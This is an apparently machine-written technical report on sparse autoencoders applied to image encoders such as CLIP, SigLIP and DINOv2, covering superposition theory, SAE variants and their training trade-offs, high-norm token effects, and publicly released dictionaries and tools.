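# Sparse autoencoders trained on vision transformers and CLIP encoders

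## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why attach one to an image encoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the internal activations of a larger, already trained network from a code in which few entries are non-zero. An image encoder turns an image into vectors that classifiers, image generators and multimodal chatbots take as input. Each vector holds a lot of information in several hundred numbers or more, but people can't read it directly because a single number often doesn't match any concept we can name. An SAE rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope each direction stands for one concept that a person would recognise, such as "striped belly".

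### Vision transformers, CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2

These image encoders are mostly vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the design from language processing with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image into a grid of square patches. An image 224 pixels on a side with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector called a patch token, which has 768 numbers in the "Base" size and 1,024 in the "Large" size. These tokens contain no information about where each patch was in the image, so the model adds a learned position vector to each. It also puts one extra vector that doesn't represent any patch, called the class token or CLS token, at the front of the sequence.

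The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base size. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector, so each token carries a running sum through the model. Researchers call this sum the residual stream and often attach SAEs to it. At the end of the stack, the CLS token summarises the whole image.

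The information in the vectors depends on how the encoder is trained. For CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. A batch of N pairs allows N × N pairings of an image with a text, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for the real pairs and lowers it for the rest. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so training compared each image with 32,767 wrong captions.

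The result is a classifier that needs no further training. One puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose vector is closest in angle to the image's. This zero-shot procedure reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 categories, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier. Each class name becomes a direction in the space of image vectors, which makes it plausible that other concepts are directions there too.

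*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which keeps this set-up but changes the loss. CLIP's loss normalises each similarity against all the others in the batch, whereas SigLIP's classifies each image–text pair separately as a match or not. This uses less memory and works better when batches are small.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 without text, on 142 million images. They used two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same image. The student is trained so that the output computed from its CLS token matches the teacher's. Some patches are also hidden from the student, and it must match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's and are not trained directly. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions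 only approximate what is in a picture, so training on them may lose pixel-level detail.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

In this report, a neuron is one coordinate of the encoder's own activations. The obvious way to study a neuron is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. This sometimes works, and researchers have found neurons in older vision networks that detect curves, but often it doesn't. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a classic vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) show the same kind of mixture in CLIP in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*.

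*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers two explanations. One is that a residual stream has no special axes. If you multiply all its vectors by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that take them as input, the model computes exactly the same function with entirely different neurons. There is therefore little reason to expect meaning to line up with the coordinates.

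The other explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with d. If a network uses these directions, each active feature makes the others look slightly active. This interference is a small problem if features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

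Sparsity also makes such a code decodable. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Suppose red, green and blue are three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Dark red (one third red) and salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) then map to the same point, so the colour can't be recovered from it. If at most two of the three vectors can be used at once, in non-negative amounts, each point corresponds to exactly one colour, but salmon, which needs all three, can no longer be represented. The researchers also prove that, in a simplified model where features are either on or off and their directions are well spread, one simple layer can recover any set of about √d active features, and nearly all random sets of up to about d/log n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of features. For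 d = 768, √d is about 28, ignoring constant factors.

The linear representation hypothesis turns this picture into a claim about real networks: activations are sparse sums of many nearly perpendicular directions, each standing for a concept. (Some researchers use the name only for the idea that concepts are directions, and count superposition as a second hypothesis.) Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write it as three conditions. For an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates, directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ of length one and strengths $z_1, \dots, z_m$, we have $x \approx \sum_i z_i v_i$, where

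1. there are many more directions than dimensions, $m \gg d$;
2. the directions are nearly perpendicular, $|v_i \cdot v_j| \le \delta$ for every pair and some small $\delta$;
3. few are active at once, at most $K$ of them, with $K \ll m$.

None of the three conditions refers to people. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that the conditions are at most necessary, because a set of directions could satisfy all of them and still match no human concept. Other researchers doubt that image encoders represent concepts as single directions.

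### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If the hypothesis holds, the task is to find the directions, and an SAE is one way to look for them. It has two layers. In the notation of Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, lightly adapted, the encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

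and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i v_i .$$

The SAE's encoder subtracts an offset from the activation, multiplies by a matrix, adds a bias, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU). This gives a long list $z$ of non-negative strengths, most of them zero if training has gone well. The decoder multiplies each strength by its own direction $v_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and each direction is an atom. A feature is one unit of the SAE, meaning an atom together with its strength.

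Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The natural quantity to limit would be the number of active features, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it, and the L1 penalty is used instead. Later variants limit the number directly or learn a threshold for each feature. The image encoder stays frozen, and training uses no labels.

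The atoms need a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could double an atom's length and halve the feature's strength, which would halve that feature's penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) normalises the atoms for this reason.

An SAE's expansion factor is the number of features divided by the dimension of the activations. Stevens and colleagues train 24,576 features on a CLIP encoder of width 768, a factor of 32. L0 is the number of features active on one token, usually given as an average. R² is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction recovers. L0 and R² only make sense together, because an SAE with no sparsity penalty can reach an R² near 1 by copying its input through, with features that mean nothing.

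### One activation, two decompositions

Take activations with two coordinates and a dictionary of three atoms, $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, each of length one. Suppose the encoder produces $x = (2.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$2\,v_1 + 1\,v_3 = (2.6,\ 0.8) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2.6\,v_1 + 0.8\,v_2 = (2.6,\ 0.8).$$

Both sums rebuild the activation exactly with two atoms, so they have the same reconstruction error and the same L0. The L1 penalty is 2 + 1 = 3.0 for the sum with $v_3$ and 2.6 + 0.8 = 3.4 for the sum with $v_2$, so training with an L1 penalty favours the sum with $v_3$.

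Another rule, matching pursuit, gives the opposite answer. It is an older sparse-coding procedure on which one recent type of SAE builds. It picks the atom with the largest dot product with $x$, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. The dot products with $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are 2.6, 0.8 and 2.2, so it starts with $v_1$ at strength 2.6. That leaves (0, 0.8), which has a larger dot product with $v_2$ (0.8) than with $v_3$ (0.64), so the procedure picks $v_2$ and ends with strengths of 2.6 and 0.8. Requiring the atoms to be nearly perpendicular would give the same result, because $v_3$ overlaps heavily with $v_2$ and would be excluded.

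If $v_1$ stands for "dog", $v_2$ for "grass" and $v_3$ for "dog on grass", the image's activation contains "grass" under one rule but not under the other, and $x$ alone doesn't determine which is right. The colour example avoided this ambiguity because its three vectors were 120 degrees apart, so none lay between the other two. A real SAE also learns its atoms, so the objective determines which atoms exist as well as how they combine. I'd therefore call a trained dictionary one decomposition of the activations, and it takes further evidence to show that it is the one the encoder uses.

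### What the features are for

Stevens and colleagues compare SAEs with several other tools for explaining vision models. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a prediction but offer no natural way to test the explanation they suggest. Concept activation vectors identify directions that match a concept such as "striped", but only for concepts the researcher thought of beforehand. An SAE finds its features without a predefined list of concepts, and it works on an encoder that someone else has already trained.

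A sparse autoencoder also lets researchers test how a feature affects the model's output by changing its value, which is called steering. Stevens and colleagues encode an activation, set aside the error $x - \hat{x}$, change one entry of $z$, decode, add the error back, and run the rest of the model. Adding the error back keeps flaws in the reconstruction from altering the output along with the edit. If setting a feature for blue plumage to zero changes a bird classifier's answer, the feature helped cause the original answer. Named features can also serve as inputs to a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that uses only the scores of named concepts, so that people can read and edit its decisions.

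### From natural images to language models and back

The idea behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came from work on images. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of patterns that could reconstruct small patches of natural photographs using only a few patterns at a time. They found small, oriented, edge-like patterns, similar to those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. An SAE attached to an image encoder applies this idea to the activations a trained network computes from pixels, rather than to the pixels themselves.

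That second use spread quickly with language models in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small models and found the features easier to explain than neurons by an automated test, though the advantage shrank towards the last layers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted more than 4,000 features from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some of those features also activated on related images, although the SAE was trained only on text.

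Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas were among the first to train SAEs on CLIP's image encoder, both in 2024. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE with 163,840 features on 1.4 million image embeddings. 35% of the features fired at least once, including features for golden retrievers, image borders and the presence of two of something. Daujotas edited individual features in the embeddings and used an image generator to show the results. The reconstruction explained 88% of the variance, but the post did not report L0.

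## How is a dictionary for an image encoder trained?

To train a dictionary, researchers choose an image encoder, a layer and a set of tokens, then run images through the frozen encoder and store the activations. They set the SAE's width and sparsity rule, train it on those activations, and check how well it reconstructs them and how many of its features never fire. These steps have no standard settings, so two dictionaries for the same encoder can differ greatly.

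### Layers, tokens and data

For CLIP, the simplest place to attach an SAE is the final embedding. It lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so researchers can match an atom to words by cosine similarity. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) trains SAEs on this embedding. Joseph and colleagues train separate SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, a Base-size model with 32-pixel patches, which lets them edit features partway through the model.

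The choice of tokens depends on what the dictionary is for. CLS tokens give one vector per image, so a dictionary trained on them describes whole images and can't show where in the picture a concept is. Patch tokens give locations and far more training vectors. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, use CLS tokens for most experiments. To steer LLaVA, a chatbot in which a language model reads CLIP's token vectors, they train on two random tokens from each image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses every token in a layer, including CLS and any register tokens (extra tokens in some newer models that don't represent a patch).

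These choices change the amount of training data. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images give 1.28 million CLS tokens, or about 64 million tokens if every token from ViT-B/32 is used, since it has 49 patches and a CLS token per image. *CFM* (2026), which builds a vision model around a dictionary of patch features, takes 196 patches from each image in CC12M, a larger collection, and gets about 2 billion training vectors.

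Researchers usually subtract the mean activation and rescale the results before training. Scale matters because doubling every activation quadruples the squared error but only doubles the L1 penalty, so the same penalty weight $\lambda$ enforces less sparsity. Zaigrajew and colleagues centre image and text embeddings separately, then scale them to an average length of $\sqrt{d}$, about 28 for CLIP's 768 dimensions.

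### How each variant keeps the code sparse

The basic SAE, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, underestimates the strength of features, a flaw called shrinkage. Suppose an activation is $a\,v$, where $v$ is a single atom of length one and $a$ is its strength. The SAE's estimate $z$ of that strength minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If the true strength is below $\lambda/2$, the estimate is zero and the feature is lost.

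**TopK** drops the penalty. It keeps the K largest encoder outputs for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. The drawback is that a patch of blue sky gets as many features as a patch showing a bird's head.

**BatchTopK** keeps the BK largest outputs across a batch of B tokens, rather than the K largest for each token. Suppose K = 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with outputs 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 2, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second, while BatchTopK keeps all three outputs for the first and only the 2 for the second. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced the method and found better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity, though it did not test interpretability directly. After training, a fixed threshold estimated on the training data replaces the ranking, so that a token's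 code doesn't depend on which other images are in the batch.

**JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each feature. Encoder outputs above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) says this separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating its strength, which removes the cause of shrinkage. The loss penalises L0 directly. Because L0 has no useful gradient, *Jumping Ahead* (2024) substitutes an artificial one when an encoder output falls within a small window around the threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) notes the drawback that one can't set L0 in advance and has to do extra work tuning $\lambda$ to get near a target. A BatchTopK SAE also uses the JumpReLU function after training, with one threshold for all features, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

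**Matryoshka** SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the reconstruction loss, and researchers can combine them with any of these sparsity rules. In the version Pach and colleagues use, the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone and $M$ is a list of sizes. For a dictionary of 65,536 features the sizes are 4,096, 12,288, 28,672 and 65,536. The first 4,096 features appear in every term, so they have to rebuild the activation as well as they can without help. This favours broad concepts early in the dictionary and details later.

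Zaigrajew and colleagues use the same name for a different design. They nest the number of *active* features and leave the dictionary whole:

$$\sum_{i} \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_{k_i} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\hat{x}_{k_i}$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ strongest features on that image, with $k_i$ rising from 64 to all 6,144. Features have no fixed ranking in the dictionary, but on each image the strongest ones must give a decent rough reconstruction, which the weaker ones refine. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal ("uniform") or larger for small $k_i$ ("reverse"). After training, one can keep any number of features, or every one with a positive activation.

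**Matching pursuit** picks atoms one at a time, as in the earlier example with $x = (2.6, 0.8)$, whereas the other variants compute all encoder outputs in one pass. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes an SAE that works this way. The difference matters when atoms overlap. On that example, a TopK SAE with K = 2 whose encoder simply used the dot products would choose $v_1$ and $v_3$ at strengths 2.6 and 2.2, which add up to (3.92, 1.76), because both atoms count the same horizontal component. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce this double counting, but the encoder still has to choose all the atoms at once. Matching pursuit removes the part of the input that the chosen atom accounts for before choosing the next. It also lets the user stop after any number of atoms. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that matching pursuit recovers hierarchically organised features that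 standard SAEs miss, but notes that the procedure is greedy and never revisits an early choice, so the final set may not be the best one.

### Training and dead features

The optimiser is nearly always Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. Joseph et al. and Zaigrajew et al. both initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature at first responds to its own atom.

The common failure is a dead feature, one that never fires. If TopK never selects a feature, the feature gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it stays dead. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains the strongest dead features, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the SAE's error $e = x - \hat{x}$. This loss has a small weight, usually 1/32, so it trains the dead features without disturbing the rest. With such a loss, *CFM* ends with fewer than 10 dead features, an average of 12 active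 features per patch, and about 73% of the variance explained.

### Two recipes compared

Joseph and colleagues and Pach and colleagues both train on ImageNet activations from CLIP, yet their recipes have little else in common.

| | Joseph and colleagues | Pach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | CLIP ViT-B/32, 768 dimensions | CLIP ViT-L/14, 1,024 dimensions, and three other encoders |
| Place | Residual stream, every layer | Residual stream after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, and the final embedding |
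| Tokens | All patches | CLS, or two random tokens per image |
| SAE types | ReLU with L1; TopK | BatchTopK; Matryoshka with BatchTopK |
| Features | 49,152 (expansion factor 64) | Up to 65,536 (expansion factors 1 to 64) |
| Sparsity | L1 weight from 10⁻¹² to 1; K of 64, 128 or 256 | K = 20 in most runs |
| Training | One epoch, batches of 4,096 | 100,000 steps, batches of 4,096 |

If each item in a batch is one token, Joseph and colleagues' single epoch takes about 15,600 steps, and the SAE trains on each token once. Pach and colleagues' 100,000 steps process about 410 million vectors. ImageNet has only 1.28 million CLS tokens, so the SAE trains on each one about 320 times. The whole run still fits on one A100, a data-centre GPU, because the activations are computed beforehand and the SAE is small.

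Joseph and colleagues choose the learning rate by trying values from 0.00001 to 0.1. Pach and colleagues make it inversely proportional to the square root of the number of features, so it falls from 0.004 for 1,024 features to 0.0005 for 65,536.

The dictionaries differ most in sparsity. In Joseph and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, between 300 and 700 features are active on a typical patch token, compared with 20 in Pach and colleagues' standard setting. A feature that fires alongside hundreds of others explains much less of any one token, so results from one dictionary may not hold for the other.

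Joseph and colleagues also train SAEs for particular tasks, to fill the dictionary with features that matter for the task. They use one dataset of celebrity faces and another of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They train for two epochs on each and enlarge the bird dataset with rotated, cropped and flipped copies.

### What sparsity costs

Allowing more active features improves reconstruction, with diminishing returns. For Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, Pach and colleagues obtain an R² of 31.3% with one active feature (K = 1), 66.8% at K = 20 and 74.9% at K = 50. Features are more monosemantic overall at small K, so Pach and colleagues chose K = 20 as a compromise. The Matryoshka loss lowers R² by 2 or 3 points compared with plain BatchTopK at the same width.

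Zaigrajew and colleagues designed their Matryoshka SAE to reduce this trade-off. They train it on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of images from CC3M, a set of captioned web images, and measure the results on ImageNet. They report sparsity as the share of features that are zero, but the table below gives the number that are active, out of 6,144. "Same label" is how often an ImageNet classifier gives the same answer for the reconstruction as for the original embedding. "Matched to a word" is the number of features that pass a strict test of whether their atom points towards CLIP's embedding of one word.

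| SAE | Active features | Variance unexplained | Same label | Matched to a word | Dead in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | about 2,750 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 8 | 0 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | about 2,160 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 29 | 0 |
| TopK, K = 64 | about 310 | 17.2% | 93.0% | 238 | 335 |
| TopK, K = 256 | about 610 | 1.1% | 98.7% | 134 | 296 |
| Matryoshka, reverse | about 1,050 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 140 | 4 |
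| Matryoshka, uniform | about 1,550 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 125 | 22 |

The Matryoshka SAE with uniform weights reconstructs as well as the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.001 while using little more than half as many active features. The Matryoshka SAE's advantage over TopK is less clear, because TopK with K = 256 keeps the classifier's answer as often as the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE does, with fewer active features, though more of its features are dead. An SAE trained at K = 64 has at most 64 active features when the TopK cut is applied, but the table reports 310, which suggests that Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the cut before measuring.

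The better argument for the Matryoshka design is its flexibility. As more of each code's features are kept, starting with the strongest few, the TopK SAEs stop improving soon after the K used in training, while the Matryoshka SAEs continue to improve.

However, the near-perfect reconstruction is weak evidence that the embedding is a sparse sum of concepts, because a code with 1,050 active features has more non-zero numbers than the 768 in the embedding it describes. The percentage of zeros can also be a misleading measure of sparsity when comparing dictionaries of different widths. At 12,288 features, the reverse-weighted SAE has 88.4% zeros, up from 82.9%, but the number of active features also rises, to about 1,425. R² doesn't measure whether features can be named, and the dictionary with the worst reconstruction in the table has the most features matched to a word.

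### Adding a penalty back to TopK

TopK replaced the L1 penalty, but Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, argue that the two work better together. In a TopK SAE nothing restrains the encoder outputs that fall just short of the cut. A feature for parrots may have a moderate output on thousands of unrelated images and slip into the top K on some of them. Jacquier and colleagues test two penalties that act before the selection:

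- The off-support penalty adds up the encoder outputs that TopK is about to discard. It pushes a feature towards zero wherever the feature isn't among the strongest, and leaves the selected strengths alone, so it doesn't shrink them.
- The ratio penalty divides the sum of the outputs (their L1 norm) by their Euclidean length (their L2 norm). Four equal outputs give a ratio of 2 and a single output gives 1, whatever their size, so the penalty favours codes with most of their weight on a few features.

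Both apply only to features that TopK selects for at least one image in the batch. This restriction is necessary because a feature outside that set receives no gradient from the reconstruction, so a penalty could only push it towards zero. In a run on CLIP with K = 32 and Open Images, applying the off-support penalty to all 8,192 features raised the number of dead ones from 40 to 2,514.

Jacquier and colleagues train sparse autoencoders on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP2 (a successor to SigLIP) and a vision transformer trained on class labels. They measure interpretability with the monosemanticity score, the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature. For CLIP on ImageNet at K = 64, the off-support penalty raises the mean score from 0.464 to 0.505 and leaves R² unchanged at 82.4%. The gain is largest for the label-trained transformer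 (0.346 to 0.474 at K = 32) and small for SigLIP2 (0.586 to 0.594). The ratio penalty usually helps less, and doesn't help at all in two SigLIP2 runs.

These scores are partly circular, because Jacquier and colleagues measure image similarity with the same encoder they are explaining. They also choose each penalty's strength to maximise the score on validation images, though they report scores on separate test images. A check based on labels is more reassuring. With the off-support penalty, the average share of a feature's activating images that belong to their most common ImageNet class rises from 22.0% to 27.8% for CLIP at K = 32, and from 24.4% to 38.4% for the label-trained transformer.

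An ordinary TopK SAE's error grows if one later keeps fewer or more features than the K used in training. The ratio penalty reduces this increase when keeping fewer features, and both penalties remove it when keeping more. For CLIP at K = 64, a linear classifier trained on the sparse code reaches about 82% accuracy on ImageNet with or without a penalty, given enough features, but the ratio penalty lets it get close with far fewer.

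### What is different about images

An SAE trained on a language model can draw on an almost unlimited supply of text. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations for their one-layer model. ImageNet provides only 1.28 million CLS tokens, which is very few for a wide dictionary, and repeating the images 320 times doesn't add new examples. With 65,536 features and 20 active per image, an average feature fires on about 390 training images, and a feature for something rare may fire on only a handful.

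Using all patches gives the SAE more training vectors, but their variety increases less than their number. Two neighbouring patches of sky look almost the same, and attention has mixed information from the rest of the image into both. *CFM*'s 2 billion patches come from only about 10 million images. Large plain backgrounds also contribute many near-identical vectors to the loss, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct them well. Sampling a couple of random tokens per image, as Pach and colleagues do for LLaVA, limits this repetition. The amount of content also varies across an image, and Joseph and colleagues find more active features on central patches than at the edges. A budget of active features shared across the batch should therefore suit patch tokens better than a fixed K for each token.

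High-norm tokens are a harder problem. In DINOv2 and some other vision transformers, about 2% of patch tokens have far larger norms than the rest, mostly in uninformative background regions. The network seems to use them as storage for computation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the effect on an SAE for layer 8 of DINOv2-base, where the largest patch norm was 57 times the median. Because the loss squares errors, the same relative error adds more than 3,000 times as much to the loss on that patch as on a patch with the median norm.

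These tokens also inflate R², which can make the dictionary seem more complete than it is. A single direction accounted for 96.2% of the variance across patches, and the SAE reconstructed that direction almost perfectly. It failed to explain 34.3% of the remaining 3.8%, but that is only about 1.3% of the total variance (0.038 × 0.343 ≈ 0.013), so the overall R² was 98.7%.

Register tokens give the network another place for this storage. In a version of DINOv2 trained with them, the dominant direction held only 4% of the variance, and R² fell to 57%. The error outside that direction rose only from 34.3% to 44.1%. Most of the drop in R² therefore came from losing variance that was easy to reconstruct, so R² isn't comparable between encoders with and without registers. Delisle and Tan trained on patches from 512 small images, and the exact percentages may change with more data, but the same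 arithmetic applies whenever one direction dominates.

Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the unexplained share of the remaining variance in DINOv2 only from 34.3% to 33.3%. Researchers can at least report R² with that direction excluded. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) instead train one SAE on the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms in DINOv2-small, which they rescale separately, and another on register tokens. This keeps the high-norm patches from dominating the loss for other tokens, but the specialised SAEs reconstruct their own tokens less faithfully than SAEs trained on all tokens, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 between original and reconstruction.

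## Which trained dictionaries and tools are public?

Several groups have put trained dictionaries online, so people can study an image encoder's features without training anything. Others have published code for training an SAE, or websites for browsing features. Most of these releases are for CLIP or the DINO family.

A dictionary only works with the exact encoder weights it was trained with. "CLIP ViT-B/32" refers to an architecture that several organisations have trained from scratch on different images. Each of the resulting models represents features along different directions, so an atom that stands for "striped belly" in one is meaningless in another.

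### Eight dictionaries for CLIP ViT-L/14

*CLIP ViT L scope* (2024), by Louka Ewington-Pitsos and Ram Rattan Goyal, is a suite of eight TopK SAEs with K = 32, inspired by Google's Gemma Scope for language models. The encoder is a reproduction of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of captioned web images. Each SAE has 65,536 features and was trained on 1.2 billion residual-stream tokens, taking all 257 (256 patches and the CLS token) from each of about 4.5 million LAION images. The expansion factor is 64, because the activations have 1,024 dimensions, although the model card gives it as 16. The Python package clipscope loads the SAEs. The suite also includes checkpoints from about every 100 million tokens, which could be used to study how features form during training.

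Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal compared the layers with a sorting test. They gave GPT-4o, a multimodal chatbot, two grids, each showing the nine images that most activate one feature. They then gave it another image that activates only one of the two features and asked it to pick the matching grid. Guessing would be right half the time. Each layer's score comes from 500 random pairs among 100 features, using only activations on the CLS token. The table counts a feature as active if it fired on the CLS token of at least 10 of 500,000 images.

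| Layer | Variance explained, all tokens | Features active on the CLS token | Sorting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 0.1% | – |
| 5 | 66.5% | 0.3% | – |
| 8 | 64.2% | 1.1% | – |
| 11 | 67.4% | 4.2% | 73.3% |
| 14 | 68.9% | 7.9% | 74.3% |
| 17 | 73.1% | 14.8% | 86.9% |
| 20 | 70.6% | 20.4% | 91.5% |
| 22 | 68.4% | 15.9% | 86.4% |

Layer 20 scored best. Layers 2, 5 and 8 have no score because fewer than 100 of the 2,048 features examined at each layer were active. The announcement, *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests layer 20 as a reasonable alternative to layer 22, which earlier work used more often. It also warns that "we have not demonstrated anything to a high degree of rigor".

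Layer 20's lead over layers 11 and 14 is large, but its lead over 17 and 22 is less secure. That gap of about five points would be a little over two standard errors if the 500 comparisons were independent, but they reuse the same 100 features, so the real uncertainty is larger. The suite has no SAE beyond layer 22, so a later layer might score higher. The test is also easy because two features picked at random usually have little in common. For example, a feature that fires on dogs and occasionally on foxes would pass when compared with one for printed receipts. The test used only the CLS token, so it doesn't show which layer has the best patch features.

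For the variance column, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal compute a ratio for each token and average the ratios, which stops a few high-norm patches from dominating the result. This measure differs slightly from the R² used elsewhere in this report.

### Prisma and the smaller CLIP releases

Prisma, by Sonia Joseph and colleagues, is an open-source library for vision transformers. It stores activations, trains SAEs, and includes tools for tracing how attention heads and layers contribute to an output. Its first large release had more than 80 SAEs, covering every layer of Base-size CLIP and DINO encoders (DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2). It also included transcoders for every layer of CLIP. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of part of the network from its input, so it describes a computation rather than a single activation. By September 2025 the download page listed 390 models.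 Joseph and colleagues also released their task-specific SAEs for faces and birds.

Prisma is the best choice for following a concept through a whole encoder, because no other CLIP release here covers every layer. It's less good for locating things in an image, because the CLIP model it uses, ViT-B/32, divides an image into only 49 patches, compared with 256 for ViT-L/14.

The files vary a lot, so each one's card is worth reading. For example, *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint* describes a layer-9 SAE with 49,152 features and an average L0 of 64, built only for the CLS token of a CLIP model trained on DataComp, an open image collection. The card's metadata, which would normally include the licence, is empty. Other files use patch tokens or all tokens. The file names seem to record L0 and the percentage of variance explained. If so, the recent DINO dictionaries whose names end in "1024-99"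 explain 99% of the variance with an L0 of 1,024. That is more features per token than the encoder has dimensions, so the 99% would be unremarkable.

The OSU NLP Group's *SAE-V* collection, from a project led by Samuel Stevens at Ohio State University, has three dictionaries of about 24,000 features each. Two were trained on ImageNet, one for CLIP ViT-B/16 and one for DINOv2 ViT-B/14, so they are convenient for comparing an encoder trained with captions to one trained without. The third was trained on wildlife photographs for BioCLIP, a CLIP-style encoder for pictures of organisms. Stevens and colleagues also provide two web demos, in which users change features and see the effect on a bird classifier or on a model that labels each region of a scene. The demos are the easiest way to try steering without writing code.

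The sae-for-vlm repository contains the code for Pach and colleagues' experiments with CLIP and LLaVA. It's the natural starting point for repeating their BatchTopK and Matryoshka runs or computing their monosemanticity score. The similarly named sae-for-vlms repository belongs to a separate thesis project, *Decoding Bias in Vision-Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, which provides TopK and BatchTopK weights trained on ImageNet.

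### DINOv2, DINOv3 and multimodal models

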